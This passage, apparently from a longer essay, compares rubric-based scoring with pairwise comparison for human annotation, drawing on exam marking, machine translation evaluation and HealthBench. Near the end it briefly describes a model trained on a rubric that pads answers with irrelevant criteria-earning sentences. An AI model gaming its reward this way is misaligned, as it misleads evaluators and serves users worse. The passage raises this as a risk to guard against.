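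Annotators then practice and get feedback. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report by Holmes, Black and Morin for England's exam regulator, history examiners spent a day discussing six or seven example answers with the principal examiner. Each then placed three test answers among the examples and discussed any disagreements. Some teams also set a pass mark. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 16 annotators who had to match the agreed answer on at least 80 percent of 20 practice pairs before starting work. They chose between long reports, but a team could set the same kind of test for scores.

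Once scoring begins, hidden checks can reveal whether an annotator's standards are drifting. Exam boards mix in scripts that senior markers have already marked. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes a translation competition whose organizers hid two kinds of check among the translations people scored. Some were damaged copies in which a random phrase replaced part of the text, and others were exact repeats. An annotator who keeps scoring repeats lower the second time has probably become stricter.

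Finally, developers can adjust for severe or lenient annotators. The usual method subtracts the annotator's average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores vary:

adjusted score = (score − annotator's average) / annotator's standard deviation

Suppose a strict annotator averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and a lenient one averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5. After standardization, the strict annotator's 70 and the lenient annotator's 85 both become 1. This is fair only if both annotators saw responses of similar quality. Standardization also leaves the order of each annotator's own scores unchanged, so it cannot correct one person's drift unless the developers adjust each session separately.

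### Transitive scores can still be wrong

Scoring each response once guarantees a transitive ranking, but that ranking can still be wrong. If the annotator in the mold example overlooks the dangerous advice in B, then B scores 10 and the ranking is B, A, C, which puts the most dangerous response first.

Someone comparing pairs could overlook the same advice in one comparison and notice it in the next. They might then prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B. Developers could detect the mistake from that cycle, but not from the scores. Developers who use scores can look for such mistakes by collecting repeated ratings, comparing annotators with one another, or checking the scores against an outside standard.

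The 2016 translation competition shows that hidden checks can identify unreliable annotators. Of 1,307 people who scored how well translations preserved meaning, only 735 scored the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals. Of those, 98 percent showed no significant difference between their first and second scores for exact repeats. This is some evidence against drift, but the test detects consistent shifts, so someone whose scores varied randomly could pass it. The checks also only selected annotators who were already careful and did not improve the others.

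Even with training and examples, the history examiners did not come close to full agreement. When they used the examples to rank 60 answers, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 with the principal examiner's, where 1 is a perfect match. For some pairs of examiners, the correlation was only about 0.15. Holmes and colleagues did not test the same examiners without training, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

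### What essay marking shows

Walland and Benton compared several ways of marking exam essays. In the usual method, one examiner uses a detailed mark scheme with a range of marks inside each level. In their quicker "levels-only" method, the examiner picks one level for content and organization and another for technical accuracy, without choosing a mark within either level. They also included comparative judgement, the pairwise method described earlier.

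Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays rather than from marking error. The table also shows how strongly the scores correlated with students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Reliability | Correlation with other essay | Hours for 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed scheme, one examiner | 0.61–0.73 | 0.60–0.64 | 149 |
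| Levels only, one examiner | 0.63 | 0.62 | 52 |
| Levels only, three examiners | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Pairwise, 4 comparisons per essay | 0.38 | 0.61 | 122 |
| Pairwise, 10 comparisons per essay | 0.75 | 0.71 | 304 |
| Pairwise, about 19 comparisons per essay | 0.87 | 0.74 | 568 |

Three quick scores took about as long as one detailed score and predicted the score on the other essay significantly better. Pairwise comparison with ten comparisons per essay did as well as three quick scores but took nearly twice as long. The reliability figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers calculated them differently for each method and took the figure for detailed marking from earlier studies. The correlations are a better guide, although the methods used different essays.

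Bouwer and colleagues also found that scoring was more efficient than pairwise comparison. Two students used the five example texts to score 183 children's descriptions of a school, while two groups of six students compared the same texts in pairs. Each student worked for about four hours. The average of the two scorers had a reliability of 0.91. Training made little difference to the pairwise scores, which had a reliability of 0.82 in the group with half an hour of training and 0.79 in the group with none. The study had no untrained group of scorers, and with only two scorers, their higher reliability could reflect the people rather than the method.

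Holmes and colleagues found no clear difference between methods. Examiners who marked the history answers with an ordinary mark scheme had an average correlation of 0.57 with the principal examiner, compared with 0.59 for those who ranked them.

Pairwise comparison often produces very reliable scores for essays, but this may be because it combines many people's judgments. Benton and Gallacher tested this idea in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, which Holmes and colleagues summarize. Seventeen examiners had marked the same essays, and the researchers used those marks to simulate pairwise judges. Each simulated judge preferred whichever essay one particular examiner had marked higher, so its preferences were always transitive. The simulated scores predicted students' results on related tests at least as well as scores from real comparisons did, so asking people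 to compare the essays directly brought no measurable benefit in this case.

### What translation evaluation shows

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have switched between scores and comparisons several times. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the changes at WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. In 2006 and 2007, people scored how well each translation preserved the meaning and how fluent it was. In 2008 the organizers switched to ranking translations, which took less effort and produced better agreement. They replaced ranking with scores from 0 to 100 in 2017. Since 2021, the part of the competition that tests automatic metrics has relied on professionals to mark individual errors.

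Bojar and colleagues explain why the organizers tried direct scores. Agreement on rankings was still low, with a kappa of 0.36 between annotators and 0.53 when the same annotator judged a pair again. Earlier research had also found that a system could gain an unfair advantage if its translations often appeared beside poor ones, so the organizers had annotators score each translation alone. Rankings and direct scores gave similar overall results, with correlations between systems' scores of 0.92 to 0.997. But the organizers could not calculate kappa for scores from 0 to 100, so they could not tell whether agreement had improved.

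As translation systems got better, quick scores from untrained people became less useful. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error, label its type, and classify it as major or minor. The penalty was 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, except that minor punctuation errors counted 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyze received a penalty of 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and 5 gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

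In the 2020 English–German competition, one of three human translations originally came last out of ten entries. With error marking, all three took the top three places. A separate group of professionals, who only scored each passage from 0 to 6, also put them in the top three, so the annotators' expertise may have mattered more than the detailed error list.

Even professionals applied the error categories very differently. Kocmi and colleagues compared two groups who had marked the same translations. The first group marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage, and the second marked 3.37. When the first group repeated the work two months later, only 29 percent of the errors an annotator marked overlapped with errors the same annotator had marked before.

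Kocmi and colleagues proposed a simpler method, which took about 30 percent less time. Annotators mark errors as major or minor, without labeling their type, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Scores from two groups of annotators had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for full error marking, although the two groups in the second comparison had used different software. It's less clear whether individual annotators were more consistent with the simpler method. When they scored again after two months, the correlation between their old and new scores was 0.40 with the simpler method and 0.19 with full error marking. By a measure that considers only the order of the scores, full error marking did better, at 0.21 against 0.15, though all of these figures are low.

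*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of scores and choices. The same professionals judged the same translations in three ways. The researchers converted every judgment into a win, a loss or a tie and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

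| Method | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Side-by-side marking had the highest agreement, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that the increase was not significant for these experts. They also collected the one-at-a-time judgments a year before the others.

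The difference was much larger in how consistently each annotator treated an error that appeared in two translations. For Chinese–English, annotators marked the error consistently 27 percent of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68 percent when they saw both together. For English–German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 percent. Separate scoring therefore has a serious weakness, because an annotator can penalize one response for a mistake and overlook the same mistake in another, and the scores will still form a perfect ranking.

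Scoring two responses side by side addresses this problem, but rescoring a response beside each rival can bring cycles back. In Song and colleagues' data, one system's average score barely changed when they paired it with a different system, although scores for individual passages could still have changed. Showing annotators all the responses to a prompt together and collecting one score for each would be safer.

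### Rubrics for long model responses

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies rubrics to long answers about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion adds or subtracts points if a response meets it. A criterion might concern a fact, or whether the response advises seeing a doctor when necessary.

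GPT-4.1 normally grades the responses. To check its grading, the developers compared its decisions with 60,896 physician grades on a set of criteria that many conversations share. Its macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both missed criteria and false alarms, was 0.709, where 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 sampled responses and got 0.707. The judge therefore performs consistently, but it often disagrees with physicians. Some disagreement is unavoidable if physicians also disagree with one another.

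Developers can also use a rubric in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns weighted criteria for each prompt into a reward. A math problem with one correct answer is a special case, with a single criterion that has a weight of 1. For open questions, the criteria can cover several qualities at once. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes research in which combining checkable answers with rubric scores worked better than using either alone.

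Scoring also takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains on groups of four responses, needs four scores per group instead of six comparisons. But each score may involve checking a dozen criteria, which can reduce the time saved.

No published study seems to have compared annotators' scores on a detailed rubric with the same annotators' pairwise labels for long model responses. In the translation study, error marking and direct choice agreed on only about 55 percent of pairs, counting ties, even after averaging three annotators' judgments. Low agreement within each method explains part of this, but scores and choices clearly cannot substitute for each other on a single pair. The two methods usually ranked the translation systems the same way on average quality.

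### Costs and possible replies

A rubric can miss what people value. *ProactBench* (2026) compared a model's ordinary responses with responses it wrote using a rubric. People preferred the rubric-guided response in 80 percent of the 144 comparisons that had a winner. They preferred it 70 percent of the time even when a model judge had given the ordinary response a pass, so the pass missed differences that mattered to them. The study had only eight raters, and one of them spent a median of 20 seconds per item, too little to read both responses carefully. People's strong preference for the rubric-guided responses also suggests that the rubric captured much of what they wanted.

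The weights are open to dispute too. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because people set its weights by hand without clearly explaining why one point matters more than another. Its own method derives criteria from medical guidelines, which makes the source of each criterion easier to check, but guidelines don't settle how to weigh clarity against completeness.

Coarse rubrics produce ties. In the mold example, a response that names a cleaner and one that explains ventilation and prevention could score 4 and 5 despite a large difference in usefulness. Two responses that meet the same criteria tie even if one is much better written. Fixed examples can also encourage people to stay near the middle of the scale, as Bouwer and colleagues' scorers did. But direct comparison can produce even more ties. In the translation study, 16 to 19 percent of direct choices were ties, compared with about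 7 percent of verdicts based on marking errors separately. Song and colleagues suspect that many of the extra distinctions from error marking were noise, so its lower tie rate may not reflect better judgments.

Direct comparison sometimes produces better agreement, as it did for search pages in Carterette's study. The essay and translation results are more mixed, so developers would have to test both methods on their own task. They could also average several quick scores, which helped more than a detailed mark scheme in Walland and Benton's study.

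A model trained on a rubric may learn to satisfy the criteria without becoming more useful. It could add a sentence about ventilation to every cleaning answer, relevant or not, because the sentence earns two points. Holmes and colleagues warn of a similar problem in schools, where detailed mark schemes can narrow teaching to whatever earns marks. Developers can penalize padding, revise the criteria as models change, and keep some criteria for testing only. These measures make the problem less likely but cannot prevent it entirely, because any fixed list of criteria is incomplete.

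Expert criteria are also expensive. HealthBench's physicians wrote an average of about 185 each, and each new question needs new criteria. The example texts in Bouwer and colleagues' study work only for the writing task used in that study. The expense is easier to justify when developers will score many responses to the same prompt, as they do in training, than when they need a single label for each of thousands of prompts.

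### Combining scores and comparisons

One compromise is to score every response and compare only those with close scores. This saves effort but can produce a cycle, as in the earlier example of a judge who used a single exam question to separate scripts with close totals. One solution is to compare only responses with exactly the same score. If A ties with B and B with C, then A also ties with C, so scores and direct comparisons can never conflict. Comparing three tied responses in pairs could still produce a cycle, but asking the annotator to rank the tied group prevents that.

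Holmes and colleagues used another hybrid. Examiners first placed each answer between two of the fixed examples, then compared it with its neighbors to find its exact position. Every answer went into a single ordered list, so the result could not contain a cycle. An examiner's preferences might still have contained one that went undetected, because an examiner who had placed an answer above its neighbor did not have to compare it with answers farther away.

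Comparisons can also help build the rubric. Bouwer and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which many people first compare a sample of texts in pairs. The researchers use the resulting scores to choose examples for each level, and raters then score new texts against those examples. Comparing pairs is slow, so this process uses it only for the initial sample, where it is worth the time.

Developers could later use a small number of comparisons to check the rubric. They would show annotators pairs of responses with clearly different scores, without revealing the scores, and ask which they prefer. If annotators often choose the lower-scoring response, either they are overlooking errors or the rubric is missing something they value. Developers could help determine which by reading the annotators' written reasons and checking the facts in the responses.
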